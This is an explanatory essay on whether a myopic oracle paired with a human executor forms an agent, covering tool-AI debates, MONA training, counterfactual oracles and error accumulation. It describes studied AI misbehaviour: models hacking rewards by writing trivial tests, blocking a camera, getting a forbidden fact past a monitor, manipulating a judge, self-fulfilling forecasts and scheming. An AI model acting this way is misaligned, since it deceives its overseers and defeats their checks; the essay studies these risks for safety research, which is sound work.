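# Myopic oracles with human executors: does the pair amount to an agent?

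## The oracle, the person and the question about them

A myopic oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers one question at a time and is trained only on the quality of each answer, not on what happens afterwards. Writers on AI safety have proposed question-answering systems as an alternative to AI agents, which act in the world towards a goal, hoping that a system that only answers questions will never acquire a drive to change anything. But a person who reads the answers may well have such a drive, and can act on it.

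Suppose a woman wants a dam gone from her river within ten years. She describes the situation to a myopic oracle and asks for the best next step. The oracle tells her to get the dam's licence from the regulator and check when it expires. She reports that it expires in six years and asks again. The oracle tells her to count the fish below the dam, because the regulator will want figures at renewal. She organises the count, enters the numbers and asks again. Each answer covers a few weeks of work, and the state of the river in year ten never influenced the oracle's training. Even so, the dam may be gone after several hundred rounds. Do she and the oracle together amount to an agent? Can they steer the world as far ahead, and as strongly, as an AI system that pursued the same goal by itself?

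*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An agent, in the plainest sense, is a system that chooses actions to bring about particular outcomes. The principal is the person who holds the long-term goal and asks the questions, and the executor is whoever carries out the answers. The woman by the river fills both roles, though she could hand the fish count to volunteers, a robot or a program. The pair is the woman and the oracle taken as one system.

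A horizon is how far ahead consequences count, and the river loop has three of different lengths. The training objective counts no consequences beyond the answer. The answer itself can take later events into account. For example, the advice about fish makes sense only because of a renewal six years away. The principal's goal is ten years away. Calling such a system "short-sighted" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which horizon is short.

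Planning means choosing a present step by its effect on later steps, and it need not look like deliberation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with chess. One program searches explicitly through a tree of possible moves, while a trained neural network proposes a move at once, having learned a shortcut that does the same job.

### Two programs that differ in one line

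The dispute goes back to a 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. They were talking about the Singularity Institute, a small group that worked on making future machine intelligence safe. In a phone call on 10 May, Karnofsky remarked that anyone able to build a computer that calculates how the world would respond to different actions could just as well have it report the results as act on them. The two then discussed this remark by email for about six weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

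Karnofsky took Google Maps as his model. The user enters a destination, and the program returns directions and a picture of where they lead. The user then adds a constraint or changes the destination, and the program revises the directions. On 18 May he wrote the idea out as a few lines of code. This code builds a scoring function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores each outcome and finally reports the action that scored best.

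A year later he put the contrast into a long critique of the institute. The relevant part, which a reader reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, sets two instruction sets side by side:

- The tool: (1) calculate which action would maximise a parameter P, given the data D; (2) summarise the calculation for the user, with the action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that score well.
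- The agent: (1) calculate which action would maximise P, given D; (2) execute that action.

The two programs share one line, and all the intelligence is in it. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what comes after it, they can choose the version that reports, and that nothing in this version instructs the program to maximise anything. He therefore expected no trickery from it. He also distinguished his tool from the oracles of earlier writers, who had tended to picture a hostile agent locked in a box. Armstrong and colleagues define an oracle only by what it does, so the tool and the boxed agent both count as oracles under their definition.

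Google Maps differs from a myopic oracle in that it shows the whole route with its alternatives, so a driver can judge the plan before leaving home. The difference matters for the river because the woman with the dam asks the oracle only for her next step, and so can judge only that step.

### The driver as the missing line

The obvious objection is that a driver who obeys the directions supplies the line that Karnofsky left out, so the computer and the driver together run the whole agent program. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen asks, "What's the point of getting driving directions if you don't then drive?" He describes drivers as "appendages" of the tool and points out that their combined obedience changes the traffic. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes the point for oracles in general. Once somebody acts on an answer, the answer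 becomes one of the causes of the events it describes, and people consult oracles so that the answers can influence what they do. One commenter under the repost of Karnofsky's text made the objection with a parody program that works out how to achieve peace on earth, reports the result and invites the user to press Enter.

The rejoinder holds to the extent that the driver obeys. A driver who studies the route and takes another road is not carrying out the suggested plan, and it was the driver who chose the destination. The value of having a person review the plan was already in dispute in 2012, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

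Tallinn had raised a harder case on 13 May 2011, before Google Maps came up. He imagined a trivial "master" program with the measurable goal of minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere, which repeatedly queries the oracle for the best packets to send over the internet to achieve it. The loop around the oracle holds the goal and acts, while the oracle only answers queries. Karnofsky agreed that such an oracle would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and said that a human owner worried him more than a stray master program.

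When Tallinn asked later that month whether adding the loop would be trivial, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely". He wrote that a program that can only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. This suggests that a human executor might make the combination stronger, although people usually assume the opposite. The argument is weaker than it was in 2011 because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

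In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned about the same loop while proposing a system close to Karnofsky's tool. Their "Scientist AI" would take a question and a candidate answer and return the probability that the answer is right, with no persistent goals and no memory between queries. A user could still turn it into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user would build a system that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then executes the answers through a scaffold, meaning ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. Feeding new observations back in could add situational awareness, an understanding of the system's own position and surroundings. In another passage, the user asks what to do, for example to build a new weapon, and keeps supplying the observations that follow from each action.

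The predictor's honesty offers no protection here. "What would an agent do next to reach this goal?" is a request for a forecast. A correct forecast is a good answer by the standard used in training, but it becomes an action when somebody treats it as an order.

The warning is a claim about what is possible. Bengio and colleagues report no experiment with such a loop and do not estimate how capable the result would be compared with a system built as an agent from the start. In their clearest statement of the warning, the executor is also software, which does not tire or refuse. They propose using another instance of the Scientist AI to estimate the risk of each question and answer, and to withhold the answer if the risk exceeds a threshold. They add that technical measures will not be enough without law and social coordination.

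By September 2026 the design itself included a scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as a non-agentic Predictor with agency in an external scaffold, which receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. The Predictor forecasts each action's consequences, and a deployment layer compares the forecast with safety thresholds before permitting the action. In the 2025 warning, by contrast, the Predictor supplied the steps itself. In the 2026 design, the Predictor's training still has a restriction close to myopia. Under the rules in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), no training signal may select a Predictor for the real-world effects of its own answers.

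Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, formalises this division of labour. A directing machine decides what to ask, when to ask it and when to stop. A "stationary" oracle answers each question from a distribution that stays the same every time that question is asked. An "agentic" oracle may instead break the goal into subqueries, call tools and revise its plan within a single call, out of the caller's sight. Wang then compares two oracles that have equal capacity to generate answers and differ only in where the loop of queries runs. One runs the loop internally, while the other relies on the caller to put each query to it. The advantage Wang derives for the agentic oracle is efficiency, since information it retains does not have to cross the interface again with every question.

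The strongest AI systems of late 2026 already run as agents. Wang notes that deployed systems often combine autonomous control with access to files, databases and the web. Replacing them with a myopic oracle and a person is therefore a design choice, and its value depends on what the pair can do and what it prevents.

### Measuring how far a system steers

Comparing the pair with an autonomous agent calls for some measure of how hard a system pushes the world. Yudkowsky proposed one in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes by the goal in question. Count those at least as good as the outcome reached, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

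$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in X : y \succeq x\}|}{|X|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes, $x$ is the outcome reached, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$. A system that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good. Reaching the second best of eight scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. Each further bit halves this fraction, so one in a million is about 20 bits.

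Counting assumes that every outcome would be equally likely without steering, which is seldom true. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, replaces the count with a default probability distribution, so the measure becomes minus the logarithm of the chance of doing at least this well by default. For the pair, the meaning of the number depends on the default. If the default is pure chance, the woman's own good sense and money account for some of the bits; a commenter on the 2008 essay complained that the measure does not separate intelligence from wealth and power. If the default is what she would manage alone, the number measures only what the oracle adds. For example, if she had one chance in eight of doing as well unaided, the oracle contributed 3 bits.

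A ten-year effort also depends on luck, and one good result proves little about the strategy behind it. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows for this by rating a plan on its expected utility, relative to all possible plans. For a sequence of $T$ steps, let $r_t$ be the value gained at step $t$. The expected total value of a plan $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

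and the plan's optimisation power is minus $\log_2$ of the share of possible plans whose expected total value is at least as high. If the woman faces ten yearly choices between two courses, she has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, fixed plans to choose from, and the best of them scores 10 bits. Now let her take whichever course pays best in each single year, and say that this lands her on the 64th best plan. She scores 4 bits, although every choice was right by that year's standard.

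The measure has known defects. It uses only the ranking, so a second-best outcome gets the same credit whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the sizes of the differences but ends without a satisfactory formula. In one attempt, adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. In small models with plans that can be counted, the bits are exact, and it helps to report $V$ beside them because $V$ reflects how much better one plan is than another.

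### What "an agent in all but name" could mean

People who call the pair an agent in all but name may be making one or more of three claims: that it can achieve as much as an autonomous agent with the same goal, starting point and time; that it meets a definition of agency; or that it is as dangerous as an autonomous agent. People who argue about oracles often switch between these claims, though each needs a different kind of evidence.

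A pair can meet a loose definition of agency and still achieve almost nothing. If an agent is whatever chooses actions in order to bring about particular outcomes, the woman was an agent before she met the oracle, and she would still be one if a pocket calculator replaced it. Under a stricter test, such as the three "pillars" of agency in Bengio and colleagues, it matters which half of the pair supplies what.

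Equal achievement also does not imply equal danger. An autonomous system and a pair might both bring the dam down in ten years, but in the pair someone reads each step before it happens and can decline if step 140 is to bribe the regulator. However, much of the fear of autonomous agents concerns goals that nobody meant to give them, while the pair starts from a goal that its principal does hold, and the principal may be the problem. The danger Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed on was a greedy or malicious user.

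An oracle and the person using it can also be dangerous without achieving much. Bengio and colleagues list designing a bioweapon as a misuse of their system separate from turning it into an agent, and the design might take only a handful of answers. A person who carries out an oracle's answers takes on a further risk with every step. In Wang's model, a wrong answer from a stationary oracle usually means one more query, but an action in an environment can make the goal permanently unreachable.

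Karnofsky said in 2011 that his reporting program would be enormously dangerous in a user's hands. This is consistent with his 2012 claim that a program of this kind is not an agent.

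## What myopic training restricts and what it leaves open

A business owner asks a myopic oracle, "What should I do today to own this market in ten years?" The long horizon comes from the question, as it did with the advice to count fish. Myopic training instead determines when the scoring stops. A judge scores the answer, and nothing the owner does with it afterwards changes the score.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method on this separation, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. They were mainly worried about hacks that take several steps, where a harmless-looking action now makes a high score easy later.

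### Three training objectives

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. At step $i$ the system is in situation $s_i$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s_i,a)$. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, $\pi$. Ordinary RL looks for the policy that maximises the immediate reward plus the rewards expected afterwards:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right)$$

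Here $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The myopic objective drops the sum:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\; r(s_i,a)$$

For the business owner this is useless by itself, because nothing done today wins the market today. MONA therefore adds a second reward:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The system receives this approval at once. In the owner's case, $r^I$ might be zero, and $r^A$ might be a panel's opinion of how well today's step helps towards owning the market.

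All the foresight that this objective rewards comes from the overseer, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the approval equals the value of the next situation under optimal play. The sum $r^I+r^A$ is then the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking a given step now and acting optimally afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained on this approval learns an optimal policy for the whole task. It would choose each step as a perfect ten-year planner would, even though it was trained only on the reward and approval for the current step. No human panel can supply such approval, but the proof shows that myopic training does not by itself make advice short-sighted.

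### Which later states the system has an incentive to control

The objective does remove a reason to influence the future for the sake of later scores. The theorem behind this claim uses control incentives. A system has a control incentive on a variable if it could raise its score by setting that variable directly. Farquhar and colleagues draw each training method as a diagram of causes and effects. A control incentive on a variable exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through that variable, to a reward that counts in the objective.

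- Under ordinary RL, the system choosing action $a_i$ has a control incentive on every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$.
- Under MONA, it has one on the state $s_i$, which the diagram treats as directly affected by the action, and on $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. It has none on any later state or reward.

In the proof, the arrows under ordinary RL run from the action through each successive state to each successive reward. Under MONA, the objective for this action excludes later rewards, so no path through a later state leads to a reward in that objective.

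The owner's mood next month and the questions the owner will ask then are later states. By this measure, an oracle would gain nothing from making its owner more gullible or dependent. But the approval $r_i^A$ is among the things worth controlling, so the system can still gain by making a poor step look good to the judge. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does nothing to prevent hacks that fit inside one step, such as telling people what they want to hear. The protection therefore depends on the size of a step. Counting the fish below the dam is one step, but a ninety-page plan for the next decade is also one step if the oracle delivers it as a single answer and the judge grades it as one.

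### Writing tests and blocking cameras

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in small tasks they designed to invite hacking. In the test-writing task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but it was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

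The risk is that the model will write easy tests. Both methods used the same grades and differed only in which ones they credited to the test-writing step. Ordinary RL credited that step with both the grade for the tests and the program's later score, while MONA credited it only with the grade for the tests. The team trained on 649 problems and held back 500 for evaluation. They also had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it otherwise solved such problems too well to show any improvement.

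After about 500 steps of ordinary RL, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed the model's own tests but failed the held-out ones. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten random seeds for each method, MONA led to lower training reward but better programs, as measured by the held-out tests.

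A grader that scored only correctness would give a trivial test full marks, so Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the MONA-trained model did not write easy tests too. Lindner replied that the grader probably had a slight bias towards fuller tests, whatever its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason. The team never tested a grader that scored only correctness. The experiment therefore supports a modest reading, in which MONA removed the pressure towards easy tests, and the good tests came from the grader's bias and the model's existing habits. Under both methods, some programs also listed the expected output for each test input, a form of cheating within the second step that the length penalty was meant to discourage.

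The camera task is set in a toy world where the system pushes two boxes around a four-by-four grid. Each box that goes into a hole in the corner earns 1 point, each move deducts 0.01 points, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it registers a box going in. If the system first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn a point for each.

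Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that does the task as intended, and used the value of each situation under that policy as the approval. They varied how many steps ahead the training optimised. With long horizons the system learned to block the camera, but with a horizon of one step, which is MONA, it never learned to do this and pushed in one box. Random noise in the approval made the one-step system less reliable, though even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. Without any approval, the system needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

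The team repeated the comparison with a neural network. Using the team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary RL ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, against 0% and 99.9% for MONA. MONA also retrained a network that began by blocking the camera every time. This shows that MONA can remove a hack the network already knows, whereas in the other MONA runs the network might only have failed to discover it.

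The judge in the grid was close to ideal, since its approval came from a policy that already had the right solution. Heath also tried more ordinary judges, which were simple classifiers trained on sample runs to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. These runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Whether an imperfect judge can be good enough remains open.

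In the team's loan-application task, too, ordinary RL taught the model to get a forbidden fact past a monitor, while MONA did not. Another task, with two systems bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary RL never settled on the collusion the researchers had expected.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

A judge who finds a step hard to rate might prefer to see where it leads. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by letting a frozen model finish the job from each first step and using the resulting score as the approval. Hacking returned, and the trained model learned to write its summaries in a tone that nudged the frozen model towards the profitable decision. The optimisation was still myopic, one step at a time, but the approval now depended on a simulated future, so it rewarded any tactic that worked in the simulation.

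The MONA paper concludes that approval should depend on whether the plan seems good to the overseer, not on what the action brings about. This limits what a system can learn. The paper's example is from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game first looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn under MONA, because an overseer would not have seen its purpose.

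Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging than it looks. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move rather than laughing at it, and a top player of the time might have rated it well, though a strong amateur would not. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected such a program to become much better than people, because people are better at judging moves than inventing them. On this view, the oracle is limited to plans its overseer can recognise as good, but these include better plans than the overseer could devise. The business owner would still miss any plan that can be seen to be good only in hindsight.

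### Where the score for a next step could come from

The phrase "trained only on the quality of the answer" leaves open who judges that quality and how. For an oracle that recommends next steps, the judgments could plausibly come from four sources.

| Source of the score | What the score depends on | Does the oracle stay myopic? |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's opinion now | How promising the step looks before anyone takes it | Yes |
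| Imitation of experts | How closely the answer matches what an expert advised | Yes |
| Labels from a search program | How well the step does in simulated continuations | Yes towards the real world, though flaws in the simulator can earn reward |
| Real outcomes | What happened after somebody took the step | No |

In MONA, the reward is a judge's opinion of a step, and the main difficulty is keeping that opinion from depending on the step's actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers predict whether the step would help if they finished the job themselves. A somewhat less strict method, which Farquhar and colleagues think is often right, is to predict how useful the step will be if the AI carries on. Using a betting market to make the prediction is riskier, since traders may foresee that a step will score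 well without caring that it does so by a trick. In the riskiest method, overseers wait for the real result and base their approval on it, which is ordinary RL. An oracle may also explain its advice before the judge marks it, which helps the judge but adds another way for a bad answer to look good.

With imitation, nobody has to estimate whether the advice would work, but the oracle is limited to the expert's level. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as the expert if its approval is the value of letting that expert take over after the step. Imitation also copies whatever far-sighted aims the expert had. If a consultant writes each memo so that the client will need another one, an oracle that closely matches those memos will do the same, even though its training score is myopic.

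Search labels work best where the simulator is exact, as it is for the chess networks that researchers have trained on the evaluations of search programs. The rules of chess define the game completely, including what counts as checkmate. A simulator of a market or a river leaves things out, and a step can look excellent because of what is missing. On the other hand, the oracle gets no reward for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

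Real outcomes are a tempting source of reward because they are what the user cares about. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle that picks one company from a list and is rewarded a week later according to how that company's shares ranked. The paper also suggests scoring advice on research funding by funding both the oracle's choice and a random project, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. In both cases the reward covers only one question, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the next one. Within the week, though, the first oracle has an incentive to name a share that will rise because the oracle named it, so it is no longer a myopic oracle by the definition used here.

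### Would the oracle steer the person over many questions?

Hundreds of harmless answers in the loop could together lead the person in a direction they never chose. Armstrong and O'Rourke raised this worry for oracles that may only choose from a short list of safe answers. They warn that if the reward covers several questions, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Their remedy is to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. MONA separates rewards in the same way. When the reward depends on the judge's opinion, this separation removes the oracle's incentive to steer the woman with the dam towards easier questions, or towards a state in which any answer pleases her.

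Developers can easily undo this restriction by accident. Suppose a company trains an oracle on a judge's opinion of each answer, produces several versions and sells the one whose customers return most often. Choosing that version selects for effects on customers over many questions, even though no training step did. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* extends its ban on such selection to this case by forbidding developers to choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on the consequences of their answers.

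An oracle can also steer events without planning across questions, by giving answers that make themselves true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that an oracle rewarded for answers that come true, and free to choose its wording, may choose wording that helps bring about what it predicts. People who ask about future risks want the opposite, a warning that helps them prevent what it predicts. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds that an AI without situational awareness could also produce a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, so the effect need not involve any intention.

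In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 imaginary companies, each company earns a fixed profit if nobody sees a forecast. If people see the forecast, the profit becomes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 6=7.8$ after a published forecast of 6, and the forecast is wrong. For this company, a published forecast $q$ is right only if $q=4.2+0.6q$, which gives 10.5. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts would drift towards 10.5, and the company's profit would end up 75% higher solely because of the forecast. This example has only one self-consistent forecast. When there are several, accuracy can't determine which one the oracle publishes, and whatever does determine it also determines which outcome occurs.

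Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual oracle. Now and then, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and pays the reward. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets nothing, and people read the answer. With $I_E$ equal to 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for stating the expected value. The best answer is $o=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because in every case that pays there are no readers. In the experiment a small neural network learned to predict the unread profits almost perfectly. Its error for the published forecasts stayed well above zero, as it should, because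 it was predicting a world without them.

This makes a counterfactual oracle useful for forecasting but awkward to use for advice. It predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, while the woman by the river wants to know what will happen if she follows it. An erased recommendation has no results to score unless somebody carries it out anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly note that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is erased. We could instead have experts answer the question without seeing the oracle's answer and score the oracle on how close it came to theirs, but this again trains it to imitate experts.

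Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. In the loop, a person who asks every few weeks for ten years constantly comes close to breaking this rule. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasures into the oracle's planning model, so they need not happen in reality, but the answer still describes a world in which nobody reads it.

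### Training that is neutral about consequences

By contrast, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows the Predictor in the "Scientist AI" described earlier to model the effects of its own answers, because a correct forecast sometimes requires it. Training aims at a fixed target, the probabilities that follow from a prior and records already collected. Results observed after release may enter a later dataset as ordinary records, but they do not affect the current training run.

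The formal condition, consequence-invariance, is a symmetry. Take any relabelling $\sigma$ of possible futures that leaves the recorded past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. A Predictor $Q$, which gives the probability of $y$ in context $x$, is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x)$$

for every such relabelling. The rule for the training process is that it must treat a Predictor and its relabelled twin alike. A half-trained Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so the condition applies to the process and not to each Predictor along the way.

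An example in the paper resembles a small version of the loop by the river. A number moves one step left or right each round, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between one quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. A Predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting a chance above one half when the number is below 5 and a chance below one half when it is above 5, and each forecast would be accurate. Let $b(z)=Q(\text{right}\mid z)-\tfrac12$ be the Predictor's lean to the right at position $z$. Since left and right are mirror images here, a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy $b(-z)=-b(z)$. Steering to 5 violates this condition because it requires $b(3)$ and $b(-3)$ to both be positive.

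The paper describes gaps in this protection. The number 0 is its own mirror image, so a Predictor could still steer towards 0. The condition does not constrain futures that the past already determines, and its strength depends on how many symmetries the situation has. A campaign against a dam has no obvious mirror image, so it is hard to tell how much the condition would forbid in that case. Outsiders would also struggle to tell from the Predictor's answers whether it meets the condition.

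The scaffold handles self-fulfilling answers separately. A forecast $q$ should remain the Predictor's forecast after the Predictor accounts for the effect of publishing $q$. If several values pass this test, the scaffold picks one by written criteria that people can inspect. This moves the choice between futures from the training of a network to a program that someone wrote.

### Myopic training and myopic thinking

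Myopic training restricts what a system is rewarded for, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in his 2020 post *Arguments against myopic training* that the system need not think myopically. If the overseer approves of steps that lead to good results in ten years, the system that scores best is one that predicts the effects of each step over ten years.

Farquhar and colleagues grant the point, comparing it to language models, which learn to predict one fragment of text at a time yet produce coherent paragraphs. They write that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but does not guarantee that such hacking won't occur. They also cite Ngo for the possibility that a model with an instilled "character" pursues hacks that its RL training never encouraged. Their appendix shows that a longer optimisation horizon does not always bring more foresight. In one small decision problem, a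 system that optimises one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91.

Ngo's objection also applies to the approval itself. Filan gave Lindner the example of an AI writing a book, where the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the rest will go. If the imagined book is propaganda that the overseer has been fooled into liking, the first paragraph earns approval for setting it up. Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under myopic training, but thought training was unlikely to find it, since each small step towards it would have to look better to the overseer than honest work does. Filan replied with a story in which each small step does earn more approval. In it, an AI makes slightly intoxicating chemicals for an overseer who foresees feeling pleased and approves on that basis. Lindner's only answer was that the story seemed improbable.

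They concluded that the danger comes from an overseer who can predict the good result but cannot tell that the route to it is bad. An overseer will not reward the set-up if they do not foresee the later high score, or if they foresee it and understand how it comes about. Lindner thought the dangerous combination rare, but it seems fairly common in ten-year business advice, where a panel may see that a corporate structure will make money without seeing why.

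Thinking about the distant future is different from having a stake in it. The business owner is paying for the thinking. The danger is that the oracle also acquires an aim of its own that extends beyond the current answer. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith suspects that the two are linked. He argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes such aims more likely, even when training episodes are short, if their purpose is to induce long-term optimisation. Training a next-step oracle for ten-year goals fits that description closely. The MONA experiments cannot settle the matter, because they cover two-step tasks and a small grid. If an oracle did acquire such an aim, myopic training would not reward the aim, but would not remove it either as long as each answer earned full marks.

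## How short answers add up to a long strategy

A driver at junction S can take either of two toll roads. Road A costs $1, and the only way from its end to the goal costs another $10. Road B costs $3, and the rest of the way costs $2. An oracle that names the cheapest next road answers "A", and the trip costs $11. An oracle that names the first road of the cheapest route answers "B", and the trip costs $5. Both answers name a single road, but only "B" is based on a plan for the whole trip, and the driver benefits from that plan without hearing the calculation behind it.

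That sum is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which ideal approval would supply under MONA. The best expected total from situation $s$ is $V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$. If costs count as negative rewards, $Q^*(S,A)=-11$, $Q^*(S,B)=-5$ and $V^*(S)=-5$.

Always taking the action with the highest action value is optimal. Nothing follows the last step, so the action with the highest value there is the best one. At the step before, the action value is calculated assuming the best choice at the last step. The driver will make that choice, so the value is correct. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Two hundred separate answers, given with no memory of one another, therefore add up to an optimal ten-year campaign without anyone storing the plan, if each question fully describes the situation and each answer names the action with the highest value.

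### Adding up the losses

No real oracle knows $Q^*$ exactly, so the useful question is how much its errors cost. Suppose the pair takes steps $a_1,\dots,a_T$ in situations $s_1,\dots,s_T$ and collects rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$. The loss on one step is $V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, the amount by which that step lowers the best total still within reach. Since $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$, the expected losses add up like this:

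$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V^*(s_t)-r_t-V^*(s_{t+1})\bigr)=V^*(s_1)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

Every $V^*$ between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The last one, $V^*(s_{T+1})$, is zero because nothing remains to gain. The right side is then the best possible total minus the total the pair can expect, which is the pair's whole shortfall. This result is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford.

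A driver who takes A loses $-5-(-11)=6$ at the junction and nothing afterwards, because only one road remains. The total shortfall is therefore 6.

If each step of a 200-step campaign loses at most 0.1% of the value attainable at the start, the whole campaign loses at most 20%. The action value assumes perfect play afterwards, which the pair won't manage, but the calculation still holds because each later mistake enters the sum only once, at the situation where it happens.

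### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A single entry in the sum can still be large. If a wrong step ends the campaign, the loss on that step is everything that could still have been gained. An oracle that gives the right step 99% of the time, and a fatal one otherwise, has about a 13% chance ($0.99^{200}$) of getting through 200 steps. For a 90% chance, it would have to make no more than about one fatal mistake per 1,900 steps on average.

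Another oracle might also err once in a hundred steps but lose a tenth of the attainable value each time. Its expected loss is 0.1% per step, so the oracle and its executor keep at least 80% of that value on average. Both oracles are "99% reliable", but they differ in whether the world allows their errors to be repaired, which an accuracy score for the oracle alone does not measure.

One way to reduce errors is to ask the same question several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built on large language models (LLMs). According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), MAKER splits the task into single steps and takes votes on each until one answer leads by a fixed number. Suppose there are only two possible answers, each vote is right 99% of the time, and an answer needs a lead of three to win. The wrong answer then wins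 with probability $1/(1+99^3)$, or about one in a million. Over 200 steps, the chance of any error is about one in 5,000.

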